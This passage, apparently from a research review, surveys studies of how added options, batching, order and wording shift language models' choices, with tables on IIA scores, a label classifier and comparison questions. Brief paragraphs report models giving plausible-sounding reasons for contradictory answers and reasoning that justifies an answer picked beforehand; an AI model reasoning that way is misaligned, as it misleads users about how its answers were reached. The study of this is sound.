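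Buchanan and Foster also presented each menu with the labels swapped. Suppose a model prefers one portfolio by 1 nat and adds 2 nats to whichever portfolio is labelled A. The log-odds of A against B are 3 when the preferred portfolio is labelled A and 1 when the other one is. Half the difference, (3 − 1)/2, recovers the 1-nat preference without the position bias. They applied a similar correction to the menus of three.

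Their index of how well a model satisfies IIA is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the log-odds shift between A and B when portfolio C joins the menu. The index is 1 if the odds don't change. It is 0.5 if exp(|D|) = 3, which means that the odds have tripled or fallen to a third. The models' averages ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

An average score of 0.5 could come from a threefold change on every menu, or from no change on half of the menus and very large changes on the rest.

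In a separate test on pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, all 12 models always gave the better portfolio more probability. So they could presumably identify C as the worst of the three, but adding it still changed how strongly they preferred A to B. Buchanan and Foster point out that this changes the choice only when a model is close to indifferent. A fifteenfold fall in the odds, which matches Gemma 4 31B's average index, would reverse a preference of 3 to 1 but not one of 1,000 to 1.

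### The scale of a model's scores

A low index may partly reflect how far apart a model's token scores usually are. Buchanan and Foster estimate the value of a portfolio to a model as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's dislike of risk. A second parameter, κ, is the number of nats that one extra point of V adds to the log-odds. Gemma 4 31B has a κ of 1.482, so it favours a portfolio worth one point more by odds of 4.4 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B has a κ of 0.039 and favours the same portfolio by only 1.04 to 1. If adding C disturbed both models' valuations by exactly one point, Gemma's index would be 0.37 and Llama's 0.98.

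The table shows the change in odds that matches each model's average index. The last column divides the matching log-odds shift by κ to convert it into percentage points of expected return. The conversion is rough because it starts from an average.

| Model | Average index | Matching change in odds | κ | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 times | 1.482 | 1.8 |
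| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 times | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0 times | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 times | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 times | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 0.162 | 3.0 |
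| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4 times | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best index but the third-largest shift in points of return, while Gemma 4 31B has the worst index but the third-smallest shift. Llama's odds look steady mainly because its preferences are so weak.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite appears to be an exception because it has both a large κ and a high index. Its κ is less certain than most, with a standard error of 0.192, but even a value two standard errors lower would be the second-largest in the table. The answers may also have come from a version newer than 2.5, because Buchanan and Foster list the model's API name as the alias "gemini-flash-lite-latest". The rank correlation between κ and the index is −0.58 with Gemini included and −0.78 without it.

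So scale seems to explain a good part of the differences between models, but a large κ doesn't necessarily lower the index. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be almost risk-neutral, which raised its κ from 0.039 to 1.001 and its index from 0.920 to 0.948, so the shift in points of return fell from about 4 to about 0.1. A version they trained to be more risk-averse had a κ of 0.719, an index of 0.800 and a shift of about 0.6 points. Training can evidently give a model strong preferences that a useless third option hardly changes, at least for choices like those it trained on.

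Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and violations of IIA are closely related, because the models with the strongest position bias tended to have the lowest IIA scores. Gemma 2 9B is an exception, since it treated identical portfolios fairly evenly but had one of the lowest IIA scores. The pattern could also be partly due to the scoring scale, since they use the same kind of formula for both.

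### Separating a shift from noise

The scores of the GPT and Claude models have a further problem. Buchanan and Foster couldn't read these models' probabilities, so they estimated them from 50 answers to each menu of three. The index treats any change in the odds as a shift, so chance variation lowers it. Suppose a model splits its choices evenly between A and B, and C has no effect on it. With 50 answers to each version of a menu, it would still score only about 0.85 on average. (Averaging over the swapped labels would reduce this error but not remove it.)

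In an October 2026 study, Rajput and colleagues examined this problem in Jev, a classifier hosted online by the company TypeSafe. Given a text, a question and a list of labels, Jev returns a probability for each label. Every text in the study had a correct label, so the study tested factual answers rather than preferences. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls to Jev. The main run cost less than seven dollars.

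The main experiment had these steps:

1. They took 2,500 texts from three public datasets: 1,000 bank customers' queries with 77 possible labels, 1,000 other user requests with 150 possible labels, and 500 news items with four.
2. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated most probable in a preliminary run.
3. They offered Jev only A and B, in both orders, three times each.
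4. They added a third label, C, and tried all six orders, repeating the two in which C came last.
5. They measured how much C had changed the log-odds of A against B.

They measured these shifts only on the 647 texts for which A and B each received at least 5% in the preliminary run. For the other texts, Jev gave one label such a high probability that its rounded probabilities would show little.

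Jev can return slightly different probabilities for two identical calls, so some shift appears even when C has no effect. To remove this noise, Rajput and colleagues calculated a "squared excess" for each text:

y = ΔL² − (n_c² + n_2²)/2

Here ΔL is the measured log-odds shift, n_c is the difference between two runs with C on the list, and n_2 is the difference between two runs without it. On average, the squared measured shift equals the squared true shift plus the noise variance. Half the sum of n_c² and n_2² estimates that variance, so subtracting it from the squared measured shift gives an estimate of the squared true shift.

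If the true shift is always 0.3 nats and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the squared measurements will average 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125. Subtracting 0.0225 leaves 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. If C had no effect, y would average zero, but the measured shifts would still average 0.12 nats in size.

The table shows results for the five kinds of label that Rajput and colleagues added. The second column gives the root-mean-square shift, with noise removed, for the bank queries and then the user requests. The third gives the average shift across both datasets combined when C is listed last, and a positive number means the odds moved towards the correct label. The last two columns are for the bank queries.

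| Added label C | Size of shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Probability given to C | Top choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic from another field | 0.20, 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| A random label from the same set | 0.20, 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| The label most like A | 0.31, 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| The label most like B | 0.32, 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| A paraphrase of B | 0.52, 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

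Noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and identical calls gave different top choices about 1% of the time. All ten shifts in the second column were statistically significant. Among the bank queries where both labels were in contention, 14–16% of top choices changed with the first four kinds of label, and 31% changed with the paraphrase.

The most informative case is the topic from another field, which received almost no probability and so can't have moved the odds by drawing support from A or B. The shift must come from the way Jev processes the list as a whole. A shift of this size matters more for confidence than for the choice. Rajput and colleagues calculate that 0.3 nats can move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.76, so a firm that acts only on answers above 0.70 could treat the same text differently after editing its list of labels.

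A label resembling the wrong answer usually helped the correct one, which is the similarity effect. The attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way, but C was not a proper decoy, because it wasn't clearly worse than B in the way the third nurse was worse than the target. C's position also mattered. When C came first on the list, the label most like B moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.18 nats instead of 0.10. The label most like A also moved them towards the correct answer, by 0.10 nats, although a similarity effect should have hurt A.

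Rajput and colleagues work at a company called AltSlate Labs. Their paper names no funder and has no conflict-of-interest statement, so it doesn't establish whether they have ties to TypeSafe. The results are unflattering to Jev, so bias in its favour is less of a worry. The study was pre-registered, but the checks on it are weaker than that might suggest. The registration is available only on request, and the "independent reviewer" who recalculated the main numbers was the language model Claude, which had also helped design the study and draft the paper.

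### A paraphrase as a second bus

The paraphrase tested two theories of choice against each other. Luce's rule predicts that a copy of B will take probability from A as well as from B, just as it predicts that adding a red bus will draw some people out of their cars. In the rival theory, elimination by aspects (Tversky, 1972), a chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, and rejects every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this with other features until one option is left.

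Suppose a commuter cares equally about privacy, which only the car offers, and low cost, which both buses offer. Half the time the commuter considers privacy first and takes the car. The other half, the commuter considers cost first, rules out the car, and picks a bus by something minor such as colour. Adding the red bus therefore takes riders only from the blue one.

The table compares these predictions with Jev's average probabilities on 547 texts.

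| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Prediction of Luce's rule | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Prediction of elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev's result | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase took only about a third of the wrong label's total instead of the predicted half. The log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong label rose by 0.365 nats, where Luce's rule predicts no rise and elimination by aspects predicts 0.69. The result therefore counts as "intermediate" under Rajput and colleagues' rules for deciding between the theories.

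The paraphrase therefore caused the largest shift of the five kinds of added label, but that shift is also the easiest to justify. A classifier that treats the paraphrase as equivalent to the original wrong label should not change the correct label's probability, and Jev changed it only slightly. Some of the 14.7% of top choices that changed may also be switches from the wrong label to its paraphrase, which makes that figure less worrying. In a quarter of the texts, Jev gave the paraphrase more probability than the original wording.

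### Longer lists

Adding one label moved the odds by a few tenths of a nat, but real lists can be much longer. In a second experiment, Rajput and colleagues kept A and B at the top of the list and added up to 253 more labels. Some lists added unrelated labels, such as names of emotions. Others added labels from the same dataset, then unrelated ones if those ran out.

| Labels on the list | Size of shift, unrelated labels (nats) | Size of shift, related labels (nats) | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, related labels |
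|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

A shift of 1 nat could turn a probability of 0.70 into anything from 0.46 to 0.86. Accuracy fell by at most four points, so someone who monitored accuracy alone could miss how unreliable the probabilities had become. The unrelated labels did more damage, which is odd because they were easier to rule out. With 255 labels, they moved the odds by an average of 0.31 nats against the correct answer.

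Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found a shift in the opposite direction with Laya, a small open model that works in a similar way to Jev. Each time they doubled the number of options, the log-odds of the correct option against a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, depending on the version of Laya and the set of questions. Adding options therefore changes the odds in both models, but not always in the same direction. The Laya study was also much narrower, using synthetic texts that a language model had written and labelled.

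Khan and colleagues also found that the odds of a correct answer were inversely proportional to (K − 1)^c, where K is the number of options and c was between 0.68 and 0.88. If every wrong option had the same fixed strength, c would be 1. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with two options has odds of 19 to 1. With 12 options, its accuracy would fall to 74% if c were 0.8, and to 63% if c were 1. The formula predicted accuracy well on three of the four sets of questions, but it was wrong by 5 to 11 percentage points on the longest lists in the fourth, a mixed set of 35 labels.

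They then tried to predict Laya's answers to long lists from its answers to questions with only two options. This predicted its accuracy fairly well, to within 4.7 points, but predicted its confidence poorly, with probabilities off by 9 to 23 points.

### Asking about each label separately

To stop labels from affecting one another, Rajput and colleagues replaced the list with a separate yes/no question for each label and compared the probabilities of "yes". Adding labels then moved the log of the ratio between A's and B's scores by no more than 0.02. But the label with the highest score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from a list. With 128 labels, the yes/no method was right 69.3% of the time and the list method 84.9%.

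They rule out ties between labels as the main cause but don't otherwise explain the loss. The other labels may help to show what each label means. For example, "card problem" seems to fit a message about a stolen card until "stolen card" is also on the list. A model that considers each label alone can't use this information. If this is the reason for the loss, some sensitivity to the list improves the answers, even though every text has one correct label.

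Rajput and colleagues' other comparisons fit this idea. They tested Kev-4B, which scores each label separately and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding one label shifted its odds by at most 0.03 nats. On the texts where both labels were in contention, Kev-4B was at first slightly more accurate than Jev (74.7% against 72.9%). With 255 labels, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 57.8% and Jev's only to 62.7%.

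They also listed all the labels in a prompt to an ordinary base model, Qwen3.5-4B, and read its probability for each label. Adding one label shifted these odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than it shifted Jev's. But the base model was right on only 54.9% of the contested pairs, so the added label was shifting answers that were little better than guesses.

They advise using the list to pick an answer and yes/no questions to compare scores across different lists.

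### Other items in the same prompt

Other items can affect a verdict even when they aren't possible answers, as the American and European countries did in Tversky and Gati's mixed lists. Firms often put many items into one prompt to save money, for example by asking a model to grade 25 students' answers at once. Each grade is supposed to depend only on that student's answer, but the model reads all 25.

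Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how neighbouring items affect a verdict in three tasks: judging how harmful social media comments are, grading short answers to science questions, and guessing the star ratings of reviews. Each task had 2,000 items. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and then in batches of 25, using three different random groupings. Xie and Alanwar reduced each verdict to a yes/no decision, such as whether a student's answer was correct, and counted how many decisions changed.

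| Change to the prompt | Harm and science answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New random batches | 11–22% | 2.9–3.9% |
| Same batches, with different item names or a reworded instruction | 4.2–8.4% | 1.3–2.2% |

The second row shows the larger of the two trivial changes' effects, which is the baseline for how unstable the decisions already were. New batches changed decisions about harm and science answers more often than this baseline, by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions when the batches changed, 4.2 to 9.1 points above their baseline. The star ratings moved much less because few of the reviews were hard to judge.

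In one case, Qwen3-4B graded a student's answer as correct when it was alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct again in a third. The instructions in the prompt were to grade each answer on its own, so comparison with the other answers can't justify the change.

Batching changed verdicts on individual items but hardly changed overall accuracy. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy by how often a model scored a random positive item above a random negative one, and batching changed this figure by between −0.033 and +0.010. Two sets of verdicts can be equally accurate but wrong on different items. Suppose each set is wrong on 25% of the items, and both are wrong on the same 18%. Each set is then wrong on another 7% that the other gets right, so the two sets disagree on 14% of the items.

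Small disturbances can cause many such disagreements. Xie and Alanwar assume that a model gives each item a hidden score and says "yes" if the score passes a threshold. If half the decisions are "yes" and the batch accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores, the model will decide differently on 4.5% of items when they appear in two different batches. If the batch accounts for 10%, the figure is 14.4%. The number of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the batch's share of the variance, so a tenfold increase in that share roughly triples the number of changed decisions.

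Changing one thing at a time showed which features of the batch mattered. Shuffling a batch changes the order but keeps the same neighbours, while a new random batch changes both, so the difference between the two measures the effect of having different neighbours. On average, different neighbours accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores between batches. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69%, depending on the model and task, and the item's own place in the batch for 9–32%. Since most of the instability arose with the same neighbours in a different order, it is closer to position bias than to the contrast effects that Tversky described.

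### Why unrelated questions did not interact

These results seem to conflict with another finding from the Jev study. Rajput and colleagues put up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions into the same call as the choice between A and B. The average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.0006, and they concluded that users can safely combine questions in one call.

The most likely explanation is that Rajput and colleagues added questions about a single text, whereas Xie and Alanwar added other texts. Xie and Alanwar had also used Jev in earlier work on a system that moderates Chinese video comments. When they sent 16 comments per request instead of one, 9.2% of Jev's decisions changed on one set of comments and 10.7% on another. When they ran the same batches twice, only 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions changed. So Jev's answer about a text apparently depends on the other texts in the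 request but not on the other questions. Nobody has confirmed this by adding questions and texts in the same experiment, and Xie and Alanwar haven't released the data from their work with Jev.

When a language model writes its verdicts one after another, the earlier verdicts can also influence the later ones. Xie and Alanwar stopped the five smaller models just before the verdict on a chosen item and edited the text that came before it. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on harm and science answers. Replacing the neighbouring texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. Jev doesn't write its answers as text, so its earlier verdicts shouldn't influence later ones this way.

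Neighbouring text can also be relevant evidence, which a judge could reasonably take into account. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate an answer with and without six other responses to the same question. Seeing the responses changed the ratings of the same answer, but different models shifted in opposite directions, so it is hard to see how all of them could have been reasoning soundly.

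### What voting and separate prompts achieve

One remedy for batch effects is to have the model judge the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, voting over nine orders required nine times as many model calls and still left 52–60% of the disagreements between two random batches. Voting cancels out much of the effect of order, but each item is still judged alongside the same neighbours every time.

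Even when the neighbours changed as well, the majority verdict over 15 random batches differed from the model's verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of decisions. Where the two disagreed, the batch majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the single-item verdict isn't necessarily the better one. Smaller batches didn't reduce the difference much either. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions still differed from the single-item verdicts.

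Xie and Alanwar recommend putting ambiguous items in separate prompts. This costs less than it used to, because many providers now charge a tenth of the normal price or less for instructions they have already processed and stored. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each item takes 100. A separate prompt for each item would cost as much as 1,100 full-price tokens without this discount and 200 with it. Batches of 25 would cost 140 per item without the discount, so discounted separate prompts would cost about 40% more than undiscounted batches. To qualify for the discount, the instructions have to come before the item and be long enough for the provider to store.

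## How the wording of a comparison changes the answer

A model can give conflicting answers about the same two alternatives depending on whether a user asks which is larger or which is smaller. Such a conflict is an error if the question is factual, but the wording of a preference question may reflect something about what the user wants.

### "More", "less" and "equal" in word problems

In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested six models on 300 short arithmetic problems about two people, A and B. The models had to answer whether B's total was more than, less than or equal to A's. In the sample problem, A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. B does the same but with Wednesday and Saturday swapped. Both clean for 28 hours, so the answer is "equal".

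Each problem came in 14 versions. Two had no cue, and the other 12 had a cue containing "more", "less" or "equal" at the beginning or end of the prompt. The cue was either a question, such as "Did Person A spend more...", or a statement, such as "Person A often spends more...". For each possible answer, Shafiei and colleagues took the problems where that answer was wrong and calculated the share on which a model gave it.

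The table shows these rates for one-word answers, with the cue as a statement at the end of the prompt.

| Word in the cue | GPT-4o mini, wrongly "more" | GPT-4o mini, wrongly "less" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrongly "more" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrongly "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 69% | 27% | 46% | 12% |
| "More" | 96% | 4% | 25% | 46% |
| "Less" | 0.5% | 98% | 58% | 20% |
| "Equal" | 36% | 70% | 2% | 24% |

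Shafiei and colleagues conclude that a comparative word in a question reliably pulls a model's answers towards that word. GPT-4o mini's answers almost always followed the word when it was "more" or "less". Sonnet's answers fit the conclusion for "equal", which raised its wrong "equal" answers from 34% to 76%. But using "more" in the question reduced Sonnet's "more" answers, and using "less" increased them.

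The cues suggest a reason. In the examples that Shafiei and colleagues give, the cue is about person A, but the scored answer is about person B. If A often spends more, B presumably spends less. Sonnet may have drawn that inference from the cue, while GPT-4o mini may have repeated the word in it. Either way, the cue should have had no effect, because the problem gave the exact amounts.

Both models did little better than chance even without a cue. Based on the published rates and the number of problems of each kind, GPT-4o mini got 197 of the 300 problems wrong without any cue, and Sonnet got 189 wrong. Guessing among three answers would get about 200 wrong. So the experiment mainly shows how cues steer a model that has to answer before it can do the arithmetic.

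When the models could work through the problem in ordinary text, most of the error rates fell below 30%. The cues influenced answers more when the models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. Shafiei and colleagues read some of these answers and found that the model had often solved the problem but compared the two people in the other direction. If B had spent more and the cue contained "less", the model might write that A spent less than B, which is true but was scored as a wrong answer of "less".

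The same confusion could have affected the one-word answers. A model that solved every problem but always compared A with B would wrongly answer "more" in 56% of the cases where that error was possible, and "less" in 48%. Asking "Who spent more?" would avoid the problem, since the answer would be a name.

Shafiei and colleagues also replaced the two labels with "a person" and a phrase such as "a woman". When the prompt began with a question containing "more", using "a woman" raised Sonnet's wrong "more" answers from 20% to 46%. Using "a man" raised them to 45%, so gender explains very little of the rise in this case.

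### "Larger" against "smaller"

Comparing well-known things requires no arithmetic, and the answer can be a name. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of rivers, cities, buildings and other things. For each pair, they asked for the larger in three wordings and the smaller in three others, and tried both orders of the names.

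The models were generally less accurate when the question asked for the smaller item than when it asked for the larger one. This gap shrank as models got larger and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Rewording a question without reversing it mattered less, and the three versions usually produced the same answer.

Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models for the numbers separately. If a model gives the Danube's length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km, it should name the Danube as the longer river. The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers, and they would have been right substantially more often if they had followed them. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse choices.

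Two of Lehmann and colleagues' rules made the model's numerical answers look slightly more accurate than they were, but did not help it when it had to choose a name. For each item, they asked for the number in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. If an answer contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth, to avoid mistaking a date for a population.

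Three shortcuts explain many of the choices:

- **Order.** Models favoured the name in a particular position. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured.
- **Popularity.** Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous one, as measured by page views.
- **Association.** They were 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely to be right when the larger item's name was also more closely associated with words such as "largest" or "tallest". This cue favours Palermo over Islamabad, which has nearly three times as many people.

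Large things are often famous, so a model that answered from the facts alone could appear to use the popularity shortcut. Lehmann and colleagues therefore measured these effects on a balanced set in which each shortcut favored the wrong answer as often as the right one, regardless of which answers the other shortcuts favored.

Shortcuts could also explain why "smaller" is harder. A model that names the more famous city in both cases will often be right when asked which city is larger, but usually wrong when asked which is smaller.

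A simple formula based on the three shortcuts predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own numerical estimates did. The largest models relied more on their estimates, especially when the two estimates were far apart. This is sensible, because rough estimates are then enough to show which item is larger.

Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The share of answers that matched the models' own numbers rose by about the same amount, though some still didn't match. When Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning, the model often seemed to have picked an answer before it produced any numbers, then used the numbers to justify it. Some answers also hit the 1,024-token limit before they were finished.

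### Numbers and units

A quantity such as 110 cm gives the model the number directly, but it has to take the unit into account. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, measured how close such a comparison is with

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

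All seven models that Sasaki and colleagues tested became less accurate as the margin approached zero. To find out why, they fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity. The table shows the share of the variation in preferences that two of these formulas predicted for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. A comparison counts as close if the larger quantity is less than about 1.6 times the smaller.

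| Information used by the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69% | 2% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The 2% figure is low partly because the margin hardly varies among close comparisons. The 76% figure is more informative because it means that two crude cues predicted the model's preferences well, even though they can't settle a close comparison between different units. For example, 110 cm and 130 cm both have a larger number but a smaller unit than 1.2 m. A model that used only these two cues would give the same answer when comparing either length with 1.2 m, and one answer would be wrong because 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer.

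Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the cues cause the answers. They replaced the parts of the model's internal state that they had matched to the two cues with the corresponding parts from other prompts. This changed the model's answers as predicted more reliably than replacing the parts matched to other variables, such as each quantity's total size. They note that this doesn't identify the exact procedure inside the model.

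Qwen3-4B-Base tended to do better when asked for the larger quantity than when asked for the smaller, although not in every setting. It also tended to do better when the question came before the quantities and when the units were written in full. None of these changes removed the drop in accuracy on close comparisons.

Most of these tests used base models that answered immediately. In sample answers, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that reasons in writing first, often converted the units explicitly. When one quantity was much larger, it sometimes just noted that, which is a valid way to answer.

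### Reversed yes/no questions

A tester can also turn the comparison into a yes/no question and swap the names. Unless X and Y are equal, "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" should get opposite answers. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models both versions of such questions separately. Some models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and gave plausible reasons each time. A user who sees only one answer can't tell from the reasons that the model would contradict itself if the names were swapped, so the inconsistency is a problem for the model's honesty as well as its accuracy.

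A general tendency to say "yes" would be enough to make a model answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", just as position bias can hide a preference between two portfolios. If a model leans towards "yes" by 2 nats and towards X being bigger by 1 nat, it says "yes" to the first question 95% of the time and to the second 73% of the time. These contradictions should therefore be most common in close comparisons and unfamiliar subjects, where the model has only a weak belief about which is bigger.

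In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied a related change in wording, from plain to negative questions, but not in comparisons. They gave nine open models a description of a situation, such as someone's legal problem, and then asked "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions named a wrong category or added a misleading premise. The models could be accurate on the individual versions and still score near zero on strict accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model gets every version right.

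That standard is hard to meet because each case had more than 50 yes/no versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all 54 versions right in only 6% of cases. A low strict score therefore doesn't show that any one change of wording has a large effect.

Negative questions are ambiguous. Someone who replies "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" may be disagreeing with the statement or confirming that it isn't a courts question. Swapping X and Y in the comparison avoids this ambiguity, so it is a more reliable test of whether a model's comparisons are consistent.

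### When a purpose justifies a different choice

Whether a shopper should choose a cheap product or a better one can properly depend on their reason for buying. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* tested this on 12 models with 100 kinds of product. In one pair, a basic fishing reel cost $29.99 and a better one $69.99. Before asking the question, the shopper gave a cue associated with either pleasure or practical needs.

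| Type of cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about the product and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out one without overpaying |
| Shop | A selected range with staff notes on quality | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card | An ordinary bank account |
| Occasion | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary, practical purchase |
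| Focus | How the product would improve the experience of using it | How to complete the purchase and what the trade-offs are |

On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often with a pleasure cue as with a practical one. The occasion raised the premium share the most, by 248%, and the payment method raised it the least, by 36%.

We can see why a purpose might justify such a shift from the formula that the study uses for a product's value:

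value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

Suppose the cheaper reel scores 55 for quality and costs $30, and the better one scores 73 and costs $70. The better reel adds 18 points of quality for an extra $40. If the shopper values each point at $1, the extra quality is worth only $18, so the cheaper reel is the right choice. If the shopper is buying a treat and values each point at $3, the extra quality is worth $54, so the better reel is.

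When a question asks which river is longer, "more" and "less" can't change how much each consideration counts, because length is the only standard of comparison. The wording only determines which end of the scale the user wants the model to name. Similarly, a shopper's gift card or demanding project would be irrelevant to which reel has more ball bearings.

Some of the purchase cues justify a change in the model's answer better than others. A shopper who wants to avoid overpaying has stated a preference about price, and the model should consider it. According to the paper's appendix, the cues never mention price or quality, but several do, including "without overpaying" and "sorted by price". With those cues, the model may just have been following the shopper's stated wishes.

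Changing a recommendation because the shopper is paying with a gift card is harder to justify. The shopper keeps any unspent money whether it is on a gift card or in a bank account, so saving $40 is worth about the same either way. A gift card might suggest that the shopper feels free to spend more, and people do respond to similar cues, but a model that recommends the more expensive reel for that reason is guessing.

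If the cues worked by changing the weight a model gives to price and quality, a pleasure cue should lower the weight on price and raise the weight on quality. The study tested this by varying the prices and descriptions shown to the ten models whose probabilities were available. Both weights changed as expected in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. In 12%, both changed in the opposite direction, and in the remaining 62%, only one changed as expected. So a model may recommend the premium product to someone who wants a treat without weighing price and quality as that person would.

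Written reasoning helped only when the cue was explicit. Given the cue about the shopper's focus, which is almost an instruction about what to consider, all four Qwen 3 models adjusted both weights in the expected direction with reasoning switched on, but not without it. Reasoning had no consistent effect on the weights with the other cues.

Without any cue, the models' share of premium choices was, on average, 2.8 times closer to their share with a pleasure cue than to their share with a practical one. A user who wants to save money therefore has more reason to say so than a user who wants a treat.

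The cues could also carry over from one purchase to the next. The researchers put eight questions about other products before a question with no cue. Models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. This would be reasonable if one shopper had asked all nine questions, since the earlier ones reveal something about that shopper's tastes, but a mistake if a firm had put nine customers' requests into one prompt.

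### Better or worse, choose or reject

With only two options, ruling one out means choosing the other, so "Which should I buy?" and "Which should I rule out?" should lead to the same purchase. The percentage of answers to the first question that choose an option and the percentage of answers to the second that reject it should add up to 100.

People may give the same answer whether they are asked which option to choose or which to reject, just as Tversky's students judged some pairs of countries both more similar and more different than other pairs. Suppose one flat has a fine view and a terrible kitchen, while another is average in every way. Someone looking for reasons to choose may notice the view, and someone looking for reasons to reject may notice the kitchen, so the first flat could be the answer to both questions.

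The consumer study asked models only which product to choose, so it can't show whether the wording shifts their attention between good and bad points. The closest evidence is that models are less accurate when asked for the smaller of two things. But these factual questions have only one relevant feature, so the models may be failing to reverse the question instead.

A test could give models 200 pairs like the two flats, each with one mixed option and one average option, and ask in separate conversations which to choose and which to reject. The tester would present each pair in both orders and average the results. If the mixed option's choice and rejection rates then add up to well over 100%, neither position bias nor a stable preference for one option can explain it.

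The test should use pairs, because with longer lists, asking which option to choose is not the opposite of asking which to reject. If three flats are available, rejecting the worst still leaves two to choose from.

The tester should also state in the prompt how much the view and the kitchen matter to the user. Otherwise, "Which should I rule out?" could suggest that the user is worried about serious defects, which would be a reason to give the kitchen more weight. If the prompt states these priorities, changing the verb gives the model no such reason, and its two answers should agree.

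## Whether a settled ordering lies beneath the changing answers

If the prompt states how much the view and the kitchen matter, and the model still names the same flat when asked which to choose and when asked which to reject, it may have no settled comparison of the two flats. On the third view of changing answers, this is normal. The model forms a new comparison in response to each question, so a tester has no existing comparison to hold fixed.

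### Preferences that people construct as they answer

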